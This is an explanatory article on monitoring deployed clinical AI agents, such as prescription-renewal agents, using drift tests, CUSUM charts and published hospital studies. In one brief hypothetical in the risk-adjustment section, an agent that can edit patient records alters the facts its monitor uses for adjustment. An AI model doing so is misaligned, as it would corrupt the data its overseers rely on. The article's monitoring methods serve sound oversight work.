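# Drift Detection and Incident Review for Clinical AI Agents That Act Faster Than Human Oversight

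## Clinical AI agents and the delay before anyone checks them

A clinical AI agent is software that takes several steps towards a clinical goal and can act on records, orders or patients as well as give advice. It might renew a prescription, pass a patient's message to the right clinic or change a dose. Hospitals, software companies and regulators have to monitor an agent after it goes live because its behaviour or its mix of patients may change after testing. The main difficulty is timing. If the agent acts within seconds and people review its work once a month, a fault that starts the day after a review can continue for weeks before anyone notices. Drift detection is meant to catch such faults sooner, and incident review is meant to establish what went wrong afterwards.

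### What counts as an agent

A risk score takes a patient's data and returns a number, such as the chance of a serious infection, and a nurse or doctor then decides what to do about it. A chatbot that only advises returns text instead, but nothing happens until somebody reads that either. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) distinguishes agents from both by function, not by the underlying algorithm. In its account, predictive models give estimates at one moment and start nothing, and chatbots lack lasting goals and the authority to act. An agent tracks the patient's state over time, breaks a clinical goal into tasks, and executes or proposes them within set limits.

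The words "or proposes" matter because *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic) also uses "agent" for systems whose high-impact decisions wait for a clinician's approval. It describes current applications as mostly preparatory work, with humans making the final decision. Such agents raise few of the timing problems, since a person can review a decision before it affects the patient. The hard cases are those where an agent's action takes effect before anyone checks it. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a transcription error, which leaves a flawed note in a note-taking tool but can lead directly to a medication order in an agent's workflow before a clinician intervenes.

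Prescription renewal is one example. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's software verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, queries a prescription database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and can eventually send the renewal to the pharmacy itself. An agent like this can finish a case in one online session, at any hour.

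Message and referral handling is less visible, and the volumes can be far larger. Xu and colleagues' catalogue includes agents that triage phone calls, match incoming faxes to patients' charts, and process prior authorisations (an insurer's permission for a treatment before it happens). Cohere Health, a prior authorisation vendor, claims more than 12 million requests a year, or about 33,000 a day, and automatic approval of 90% of submissions. Xu and colleagues caution that such vendor figures need an independent audit.

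Autonomous reading of normal scans is a narrower task. For example, the software examines a chest X-ray, and if it classifies the scan as normal with enough confidence, it issues the report without a radiologist. Radiologists read only the remaining scans. Each result takes seconds or minutes, but the number of scans the department takes limits the daily total.

A closed-loop insulin pump, worn by people with type 1 diabetes, reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the insulin dose about every five minutes. That makes about 288 decisions a day for one patient, too many for a clinician to approve one by one.

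Of these systems, only renewal agents and most message-handling agents use language models, the text-producing software behind chatbots. Scan readers use image-recognition networks, and pumps run control algorithms more like a thermostat's. This difference affects upkeep because a hospital or vendor often rents its language model from a company that hosts it, and that company can change the model without telling its users, which is called a silent update. A pump's algorithm normally changes only when the manufacturer issues a new version.

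Surveys differ widely on how far autonomous use had spread by late 2026. At the end of 2025, the research firm KLAS had found only one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed, according to HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025). A year later, Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reported that 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators had at least one live agentic workflow. Imprivata, which sells access-management software, commissioned a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders in which 28% reported a deployment and another 44% a pilot, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*.

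The surveys probably disagree largely because they counted different things and reached different people (Black Book states that its results are not national adoption rates). The most useful figures separate the kinds of work. In a 2026 Bessemer Venture Partners and Bain & Company poll of 226 healthcare executives, 67% reported semi- or fully autonomous agents for billing and payment, 49% for the front office, and 4% for clinical work, according to TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts*. The 4% includes semi-autonomous systems, so the share with agents that act on patients before any clinician looks is presumably smaller. Hospitals in India also use clinical AI mainly as a support tool, according to a Bain and HealthQuad report covered in Indian Pharma Post's *AI adoption in Indian hospitals remains largely at pilot stage* (2026).

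These are early days, but 72% of the leaders in the Imprivata survey said that people in their organisation at least occasionally deploy agentic tools without the IT department's approval. If a hospital doesn't know an agent is running, it can't work out how long it would take to notice a fault in it.

### Three different things that can change

People often use "drift" for any decline after launch. That runs together changes with different causes, which show up in different places.

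Data shift is a change in the patients, measurements or records that reach the system. Epic, the maker of a widely used hospital record system, supplies a model that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Xu and colleagues report that across 24 hospitals, the model's alerts rose by 43% within three weeks of the first Covid-19 case, although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). The most likely explanation is that the mix of patients had changed, not the software.

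The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same. Suppose a hospital had built a score in the spring of 2020 to predict death among ventilated Covid-19 patients. That summer, the steroid dexamethasone came into routine use and reduced deaths in this group. Patients with the same age, oxygen level and blood results as before were now more likely to survive, so the score would have overstated their risk. A monitor that checked only the incoming data might have missed the change.

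Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the agent does with comparable cases, whether or not its accuracy has changed. For example, a renewal agent might ask every patient about new medicines and then, after a silent update, ask only two in three. Most patients have no new medicine to mention, so nearly all the renewals would still be correct and the error rate would hardly change, even though the agent now skips a check it was meant to make for a third of patients. Xu and colleagues describe this drift as less consistent verification steps, or a change in how far the agent works through a task across repeated runs. They argue that detecting it requires a behavioural baseline over repeated conditions, and that most AI monitoring lacks one. A baseline is the record from an accepted period against which people compare later behaviour.

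The word "comparable" in that definition separates changes in the agent from changes in its patients. If sicker patients start to apply and the agent refers more of them to a doctor, the rise in referrals is due to data shift, because the agent would have referred the same patients last year. If the patients are the same and referrals still rise, the agent itself has changed.

### Before, after, or only sometimes

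Review before action means that a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. A faulty agent can stay faulty for a long time, but its wrong decisions reach patients only if the clinician misses them. The drawback is that the agent can work no faster than the clinicians who approve its decisions.

In review after action, a clinician checks decisions that have already taken effect. A clinician who reads every decision can still find each recognisable error, but only after the agent has acted on it. In sampled review, the clinician reads only a fraction of the decisions, perhaps one in ten, which takes much less time but leaves the decisions about most patients unread. An organisation can move from one form of oversight to another as its confidence grows. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah's prescribing pilots begin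 by requiring approval of every case and relax that requirement in stages.

Referral is different, because the agent itself hands difficult cases to a clinician. This is useful, but it depends on the agent recognising that a case is difficult, and the agent's fault may be that it fails to do so. A clinician who sees only referred cases learns little about the ones that went wrong unnoticed.

### What a delay costs

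A hypothetical agent renews prescriptions for a group of clinics. It handles 200 requests a day, refers 56 of them (28%) to a clinician, and renews the other 144 on its own. It normally renews two requests a day wrongly, which is 1% of all requests but 1.4% of the renewals it issues itself. These figures are invented, except that the 28% matches the share that software in one Utah pilot passed to physicians, according to the first results in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

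Now a fault appears, and the wrong renewals rise from 1% of requests to 3%, or six a day. Two of the six would have happened anyway, so the fault adds four a day for as long as the agent runs in that condition. The length of that period is the oversight lag: the time from the start of the fault until somebody stops or corrects the agent. Multiplying out gives

> extra errors = decisions per day × rise in error rate × oversight lag in days

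and for a lag of 19 days

> 200 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 19 = 76 extra wrong renewals.

The agent makes 114 wrong renewals in those 19 days. No one can tell from a single wrong renewal whether it is one of the 76 extra ones or one of the 38 that would have happened anyway.

The lag has three parts, which add up:

> oversight lag = detection + decision + stopping

Detection runs from the start of the fault to the alarm. Decision is the time people need to believe the alarm, look into it and agree to act. Stopping is the time needed to suspend the agent and send its requests to somebody else. The 19 days might consist of 14 for detection, four for decision and one for stopping. Each day of delay adds four wrong renewals whichever part it falls in, so decision and stopping matter as well as detection, the technical part. If only a committee that meets weekly can suspend the agent, waiting for the next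 meeting can add up to 28 wrong renewals after the alarm.

The formula assumes that the error rate jumps and then stays level. If the rate instead climbs evenly from 1% to 3% over the 19 days, the average rise is half as large, which halves the number of extra errors to 38. But a slow climb is usually harder to detect, so the lag will tend to be longer.

### Why speed makes the same lag worse

If a clinician who renews 20 prescriptions a day developed the same bad habit and nobody noticed for the same 19 days, the result would be about eight extra wrong renewals. An agent that handles 2,000 requests a day would produce 760. The agent's speed increases the first term of the formula, but human oversight still runs on monthly reports, weekly meetings and office hours.

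A busier agent also generates evidence faster, which partly offsets the larger number of errors it makes. If an alarm needs a certain number of cases rather than a certain number of days, then 14 days of detection at 200 requests a day amounts to 2,800 cases, which an agent with 2,000 requests a day reaches in 1.4 days. With decision and stopping still taking five days, the lag falls to 6.4 days and the agent makes 256 extra errors instead of 760. At this volume, 200 of the 256 occur after the alarm, during the five days people take to decide and stop the agent.

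The offset works only when evidence arrives along with the decisions. If the first sign of a wrong renewal is a hospital admission six weeks later, a faster agent just processes renewals for more patients before the first error can be detected.

An insulin pump acts much faster than any renewal agent but is in one respect easier to supervise. Over a 19-day lag, it would make 5,472 dosing decisions for a single patient, which would be intolerable if nothing checked them. But a glucose sensor returns a new reading every few minutes, so the effect of a bad dose starts to show within hours at most, and the pump has built-in limits on how much insulin it will deliver. The renewal agent has no comparable limits, and after it sends a prescription, it receives no information about the outcome unless somebody arranges for it.

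### Errors that somebody can still undo

So far every extra error has counted the same, but some errors clearly do more harm than others. Xu and colleagues contrast tasks such as scheduling and billing, where failures are more often recoverable, with tasks that involve clinical reasoning. A clerk who finds a misdirected message can forward it, but if it was a referral for suspected cancer that sat in the wrong inbox for three weeks, the patient's care has still been delayed. Similarly, a radiologist can re-read a stored scan that the software wrongly labelled normal, but the disease has had time to grow in the meantime.

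The pharmacy can cancel a wrong renewal made by the renewal agent until the patient collects the medicine. If patients collect two days after the renewal, then on the day the agent stops, staff can still intercept about eight of the 76 wrong renewals, provided they can tell which ones are wrong. Patients have already collected the other 68. Somebody can phone them, and a call and a blood test will put things right for many, but may not for a woman who has become pregnant while taking one of the common blood-pressure drugs that can injure a fetus.

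The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies the same reasoning when choosing what to test, and is less willing to test a system when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. For a system already in use, the relevant comparison is between the oversight lag and the time in which an action remains reversible. With a two-day window for reversal and a 19-day lag, faster detection protects patients mainly by reducing the number of wrong renewals the agent issues, and does little to help staff reverse them. To reverse most of them, the clinics would need a lag of under four days, or a check that runs before the prescription is sent.

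## Detecting changed inputs and outputs before outcomes are known

Harm from a wrong renewal may take weeks to appear, but clinics using the hypothetical renewal agent need an oversight lag of under four days to reverse most of its errors, so they can't wait for outcomes. On the day of each decision, they have the agent's input (ages, medicines, blood results, answers to questions) and its output (a renewal or a referral). A monitor can compare both with earlier records without knowing whether any single decision was right.

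Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should run this comparison as a formal statistical test with a known false alarm rate, because most current checks are manual and sporadic. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. The paper covers predictive models but not language models, though comparing inputs works much the same way for both because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

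### From baseline to alarm

Someone first has to choose a baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the first month after approval, allows current inputs and outputs to be compared with what people originally accepted. But it becomes outdated, partly because models can change the records later used as their inputs. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could make those models, and others, less accurate.

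A moving baseline, such as the previous three months, adapts to seasons and ordinary change. It also makes a slow decline hard to detect, because each month looks much like the one before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes such a decline in a study that followed four models for two and a half years. The study found that the models could stay effective for over a year but declined gradually.

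The next choice is the window, the group of recent cases to compare with the baseline. A short window can reveal a change sooner, but it holds few cases, so chance alone produces large differences. Requests probably also vary by day of the week, which is a good reason for the window to cover whole weeks.

The monitor then computes a distance between the window and the baseline, and tests whether chance could explain it. One general test is to pool all the cases, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, compute the distance again, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, the monitor raises an alarm.

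### Three distances and a classifier

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares one numerical feature at a time. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of cases at or below x. Then

> D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_baseline(x)| over all x.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a variable in baseline and recent cases. If 70% of baseline patients were under 65 and only 60% of recent ones are, D for age is at least 0.10. The usual 5% significance threshold for D is about 1.36 × √(1/m + 1/n), where m is the number of baseline cases and n the number of recent ones. A D of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable with 100 cases in each group but strong evidence of a change with 1,000 in each.

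The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, needs the cases in bands. If b is the baseline share of a band and r its recent share,

> PSI = the sum over all bands of (r − b) × ln(r / b).

Each band whose share has risen or fallen adds a positive amount to the PSI, and a band whose share has doubled adds more than one whose share has grown by a tenth. As a rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a large change, but these limits don't account for the number of cases.

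Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many features at once. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is 1 for two identical patients and falls towards 0 as they become less alike:

> MMD² = average k within the baseline + average k within the recent group − 2 × average k between the groups.

If nothing has changed, recent patients resemble baseline patients about as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. If the groups differ, patients resemble their own group more than the other group, and the result rises. Dolin and colleagues recommend the method for data with many features but warn that it needs a suitable kernel.

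The last approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new. Staff label the baseline cases "old" and an equal number of recent cases "new", train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. Suppose it classifies 540 of 1,000 test cases correctly. Chance alone would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 540 is good evidence of a change. The features the classifier relies on most suggest where to look for the change. Staff have to remove anything that reveals the date, such as a record number that increases with each patient, or the classifier will separate the groups perfectly even if nothing else has changed.

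### A small example

Suppose the renewal agent's baseline is its first 30 days, when it handled 6,000 requests. In that month, 20% of the patients were under 40, 50% were 40 to 64, and 30% were 65 or older. A nearby practice closes, and many of its older patients move to the clinics. The shares then become 15%, 45% and 40%.

The population stability index is

> (−0.05 × ln 0.75) + (−0.05 × ln 0.90) + (0.10 × ln 1.33) = 0.014 + 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.048,

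which the convention counts as little change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, measured at the edges of the age bands, is 0.10 (the gap at age 65). For a window of seven days, or 1,400 requests, the 5% limit is 0.040, so this test raises an alarm with plenty to spare. The two methods disagree because PSI's convention asks whether the shift is big, while the test asks whether it is real.

The window length also determines the detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm. On the third day after a change, a seven-day window that moves forward daily still contains four days of old cases. The measured gap is then about three-sevenths of 0.10, or 0.043, which is just over the limit, so the delay is about three days. With a one-day window, the limit rises to 0.098, which is so close to the full gap of 0.10 that random variation determines whether the monitor raises an alarm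 on any given day.

The one-day window also produces more false alarms. When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm on average every 20 days, or every 4,000 requests. Testing separate weekly windows would lengthen this false-alarm interval to 28,000 requests.

### More features, more false alarms

A real monitor would track more than age. If the clinics test 20 unrelated features, each at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Staff who get a false alarm in most rounds will soon stop investigating alarms.

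The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. This raises the limit for the seven-day window from 0.040 to 0.054, and the monitor now detects the shift to older patients on the fourth day. If the shift had come with the fault from the first section, which caused four extra wrong renewals a day, that day would have added four more. For monitors that run continuously, Dolin and colleagues point to less strict methods, which limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

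Another remedy is to run fewer tests. A predictive model condenses a patient's features into one or a few numbers, and a monitor can test those instead of every feature. This takes little computation and focuses on changes that affect the model's outputs, but it can miss changes that should affect those outputs but don't.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study discussed here, used this approach with the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, its model used 91 features, mostly blood tests, scans and administrative data, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Testing each feature separately at the 5% significance level would have produced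 an average of four or five false alarms per round.

The team first tried several detectors on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the data. The best combination was maximum mean discrepancy applied to the model's outputs. They then used it in situations where they expected trouble, and the results were not always what one would have guessed:

| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
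|---|---|
| Younger patients | Yes, and more so the younger they were |
| Men or women only | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Change in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (for heart failure and clots) one hospital ran | Yes |
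| Covid-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in a 14-day window | Yes |

The upgrade of a laboratory test sounds like a more serious change than a change in how often doctors order one. Yet the upgrade produced no detectable shift, while the changes in ordering came with large losses for some patients. The AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. (AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1.)

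The Covid-19 rows show that a long window can hide a brief shift. When the team compared the whole period with earlier years, the first wave was too small a part of it to stand out. A 14-day window, moved forward one day at a time, detected a shift in April 2020, the month of the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Subasri and colleagues also replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 to see what would have happened if alarms had triggered retraining. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays per test and a p-value limit of 1%, and they drew on the previous 60 days of data to allow for late outcomes. Retraining therefore requires known outcomes, even though the alarm does not. The renewal agent would take five days to supply 1,000 cases, and if the clinics rent its language model, they may be unable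 to retrain it. In that case, they could only restrict it, stop it or ask for an earlier version.

### The gain of 0.44

In the paper's replay of old records, the model updated on alarm had an AUROC 0.44 higher during the Covid-19 pandemic than the same model left locked. This does not show that the updated model performed better than it had before the pandemic, or that updating on alarm works better than updating at fixed intervals.

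A gain of 0.44 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored 0.56, barely better than chance. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for groups of diagnoses. If the updated model scored in that range, the locked one scored between 0.31 and 0.43, meaning it usually gave higher risks to survivors than to patients who died. I doubt that a model based largely on blood tests would fail so badly, especially when the detector found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole.

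The figure may be a misprint for 0.04, since training across all the hospitals produced gains of that size, but this is a guess. The safer reading is that updating helped by an unknown amount.

### Monitoring several hospitals at once

A vendor whose software runs in many hospitals can monitor all the cases together or each hospital separately. Pooling gives more cases but can hide a fault at one site. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, using a model that predicts from breast MRI scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will clear a tumour. They divided about 300 test cases among four simulated sites, altered some of the model's outputs, and checked whether a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the changes.

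The pooled monitor missed 45% of the altered batches, although most of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered batches caught, was 0.671 out of 1. Monitors with a separate baseline for each site scored 0.774. Site monitors that shared one global baseline caught 90% of the altered batches but also raised alarms on 35% of the unaltered ones, presumably because the sites differed from the start.

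A new hospital has no baseline of its own, so the team also tried an adaptive baseline that starts from the global one and gradually gives more weight to local cases. The adaptive baseline scored 0.743. The monitor updates it only when no drift is detected, which keeps out obvious faults, but a change slow enough to stay under the limit could still enter the baseline.

These results slightly favour separate monitoring. The scores varied by 0.15 to 0.21 around their averages, more than the gap between the methods, and two of the four sites had baselines of only 11 and 14 cases. The drift was artificial, and the lead authors work for Quibim, a medical imaging company.

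Hospitals often can't send patient data elsewhere. With federated monitoring, each hospital runs the monitor on its own computers and shares only summary results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. The test used two commercial chest X-ray products and stored images, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system.

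At the first site, the monitor flagged 78 images as unusual, many because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. These flags are useful for quality control, but their number is a poor measure of drift. The team set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of distances in the same images, and a threshold set this way would flag slightly under a tenth of almost any collection.

The monitor also tracked how often each product reported each finding, after adjustment for age and sex. It used cumulative sum charts, which add up small departures from the expected rate. Four findings produced a signal, including a mass in the centre of the chest, which was reported more often. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. At that rate, tracking 20 findings for each of two products, with separate charts for rises and falls, would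 take 80 charts and produce four false signals on average. Luis and colleagues accept that some of their signals may be due to chance.

The second site has no such results, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team extracted them. The team had only a record of how often the human readers agreed with the software. Agreement there rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions, according to the fitted model, while it stayed level at the first site. Without correct answers, nobody can tell whether the second site's readers had learned when to trust the software or had become less critical of it. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, and the study is stronger evidence that the system can run in a hospital than that it catches faults.

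### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The best-known real shift in outputs is the surge in alerts from Epic's sepsis model in the first weeks of Covid-19, which Xu and colleagues describe. Alerts per patient more than doubled, so a monitor tracking that rate could have detected the shift without any confirmed diagnoses. The total number of alerts would have understated the shift because there were fewer patients. But a hospital could not have determined from either measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Covid-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and organ failure, and some of the patients who triggered those alerts were surely in danger. Turning the model off as soon as the monitor detected the shift might have lost useful warnings, while leaving it on might have overwhelmed nurses with alerts.

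### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment* (2023), an earlier version of the Toronto work by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, reports that the detector found a significant shift for patients aged 45 to 64, but the AUROC did not fall. The arrival of older patients at the clinics in the example might be equally harmless if the agent handles their requests as well as it handles other patients' requests.

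Suppose one laboratory changes its file format, and abnormal kidney results from four patients a day start to arrive blank. The agent treats a blank as normal, so each day it wrongly renews four extra prescriptions that it should have referred to a clinician. This is the fault described in the first section. The age monitor doesn't raise an alert because the patients' ages haven't changed.

The outputs do change slightly, with referrals falling from 56 a day to 52, or from 28% of requests to 26%. A seven-day window can't reliably distinguish a fall this small from random variation, and even a 14-day window has only about an even chance of raising an alarm. By the end of those 14 days, the agent has made 56 extra wrong renewals.

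A simple count of blank kidney results would do far better. If two blanks a day is normal and the number rises to six, an alarm set at six would usually go off within about two days, and it would give a false alarm about once every two months. But somebody has to think of counting blanks before the fault occurs. General tests cover faults that nobody foresaw, but they are slow when only a few patients are affected.

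Some shifts involve features that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage. Its developers may validate it on images from many sites, but it may then be used mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras. If the software does worse on such images, its real accuracy will be lower than the published figure. Monitoring patient attributes can't reveal the cause if nobody has recorded image quality.

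### More disease or different patients

Dolin and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from label shift. In covariate shift, the patients change, but the same features still imply the same risk. In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, as flu does in flu season, but patients who have it look the same as before. Both can change the inputs and the outputs, but they need different corrections, so a team can respond to a correct alarm with the wrong repair.

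Suppose the renewal agent estimates each patient's chance of having a side effect that needs a doctor, and refers anyone whose estimate is above 40%. The share of patients with such a side effect then rises from 10% to 20%.

One possible cause is a new formulation of the drug that makes the side effect more common without changing the symptoms reported by those who have it. This is label shift, and it makes the agent's estimates too low. The overall odds of the side effect have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose answers used to indicate a 30% chance had odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 0.96, or a 49% chance, so the agent should refer her.

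The other possible cause is that more of the patients are old, the side effect was always more common in old people, and the agent already takes age into account. In that case, an estimate of 30% is still accurate. If staff apply the correction anyway, the agent will refer many patients who don't need to see a doctor. If staff instead leave the estimates uncorrected after the formulation has changed, the agent will renew prescriptions for patients it should have referred.

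The inputs help distinguish the two causes, since the ages change a lot in the second case and much less in the first. But the two causes can occur together, and then staff need to find out which recent patients actually had the side effect.

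## Detecting a rising error rate from late and incomplete outcomes

Changes in an agent's inputs and outputs can show that something is different, but telling whether it is making more mistakes requires known outcomes. Suppose clinicians review a random 10% of the renewal agent's requests, which is 20 a day, and record whether each decision was right. Normally about one decision in 100 is wrong, and the clinics want to know as soon as possible if that rises to three in 100.

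### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

Running a significance test on the accumulated errors every day at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, because that figure applies to a single test on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the error rate hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests of a growing total, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches certainty if the testing never stops. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains the same problem in clinical trials. Researchers want to check the results early so that patients don't keep receiving an inferior treatment, but then they need a test that allows for the repeated checks.

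A growing total also hides new faults. After a year, the clinicians have reviewed 7,300 requests and found about 73 errors. If the error rate then triples for 15 days, they find nine errors instead of three in the next 300 requests. The total is then 82 instead of the expected 76, a difference well within random variation.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by discarding the credit from good periods. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes after each reviewed case t:

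> S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w)
>
> w = ln(p1 / p0) after an error
>
> w = ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)) after a correct decision

Here p0 is the accepted error rate and p1 is the higher rate the clinics want to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

With p0 at 1% and p1 at 3%, an error adds 1.10 to S and a correct decision subtracts 0.020, so it takes 54 correct decisions to cancel one error. At the normal rate, errors come about 100 cases apart, and S has usually returned to zero before the next one. At 3% they come about 33 cases apart, so S loses only about 0.7 of the 1.10 before the next error, and it climbs. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, points out that without the floor at zero, a run of good results just before a decline would delay the alarm.

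Once the error rate is 3%, the average gain per reviewed case is

> 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132.

With a threshold of 4, an alarm takes about 300 reviewed cases (4 ÷ 0.0132). At 20 reviews a day, that is 15 days. The agent handles 3,000 requests in that time and makes 60 extra wrong renewals.

This first-order estimate assumes that S climbs steadily from zero. S actually moves in jumps and can't go below zero, and a fuller calculation gives an average of about 260 cases, or 13 days. Individual delays vary a lot around either figure because the alarm needs at least four errors, and luck partly determines when those turn up in the sample. Fifteen days is a reasonable round number for planning.

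If the fault were half as big and raised the error rate only to 2%, the same chart would need about 650 cases, or 33 days, to detect it. But it would add only two wrong renewals a day, so there would be about 65 by then, much the same as for the larger fault.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold lengthens the interval between false alarms, as the clinics want, but it also delays detection. The detection delays below are first-order estimates, and the false-alarm intervals come from the fuller calculation.

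| Threshold | Detection delay | Extra wrong renewals | False-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 230 reviewed cases, 11.5 days | 46 | 2,600 reviewed cases, 4 months |
| 4 | 300 reviewed cases, 15 days | 60 | 7,800 reviewed cases, 13 months |
| 5 | 380 reviewed cases, 19 days | 76 | 22,000 reviewed cases, 3 years |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about four days but nearly triples the time between false alarms. This is worthwhile if false alarms cause serious problems, but not if patients are being harmed during the added delay.

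These intervals assume that the clinics know the normal error rate, which they may not. In the first 30 days, the clinicians would review 600 requests and expect six errors at a rate of 1%, or nine at 1.5%. Chance alone can easily produce that difference. If the true rate is 1.5% and the clinics set the chart for 1%, the false-alarm interval falls from 7,800 cases to about 1,600, or 80 days. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in simulations. Its version of the chart allows for uncertainty about the baseline, but still gave more false alarms than intended when the baseline was small.

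The 15 days also leave out the time clinicians take to review a request. If a review takes two days, the alarm comes after 17 days. The first section's four days for a decision and one day for stopping bring the oversight lag to 22 days, with 88 extra wrong renewals. Reviewing all 200 requests a day would cut the 15 days to 1.5, but the total lag would still be 8.5 days, too long to reverse most of the errors before patients collect their medicine.

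### Allowing for harder cases

When the older patients from the closed practice arrive, the agent may make more errors simply because their prescriptions are more complicated. Risk adjustment allows for this. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes it as judging results in the light of characteristics that patients already had before the operation. In the version that *Debate* sets out, each patient has an expected probability p of a bad outcome, and R is the rise in the odds that the monitor should detect:

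> w = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a bad outcome
>
> w = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a good outcome

Suppose R is 3. A correct decision subtracts 0.004 from the score for a healthy 30-year-old with an expected error rate of 0.2%, and 0.095 for a 78-year-old on eight medicines with an expected rate of 5%. An error adds about the same in both cases (1.09 and 1.00). More complicated patients therefore have more errors, but each correct decision for them also subtracts more, so S stays low as long as the agent does no worse than expected.

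The drawback is that if the agent already mishandled 5% of complicated requests during the baseline period, the adjusted chart counts that rate as normal. An agent that can edit records might also change the facts used for the adjustment, so the clinics should use facts recorded before the agent acted.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. For hospital mortality, Rasmussen et al. (2018) suggest comparing death rates before and after the alarm in different patient groups to decide where to investigate.

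### Tests that finish and tests that don't have to

The sequential probability-ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the same weights without the floor at zero. It adds cases until the score crosses one of two limits, then accepts p1 as the error rate if the score crossed the upper limit, or p0 if it crossed the lower one. According to lecture notes from the University of Oxford, no sequential test whose chances of a wrong conclusion are as low needs fewer cases on average.

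For the renewal agent, suppose the clinics accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a rise to 3%. The limits are then 2.89 and −2.25, and the test needs about 180 cases on average if the rate is 3%, or about 215 if it is 1%. This test suits a question that needs one answer, such as whether a new version is as safe as the old one. Continuous monitoring needs a new test each time the old one finishes. CUSUM in effect does this by restarting whenever the score reaches zero.

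*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted form of the test, with the same two error rates, to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test looked for hospitals where the odds of death within 30 days were at least twice the expected odds. In 83 hospital-years, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's own reports identified five cases at two hospitals. The state's reports were also a statistical judgement, so a disagreement between them and the test doesn't show which was right.

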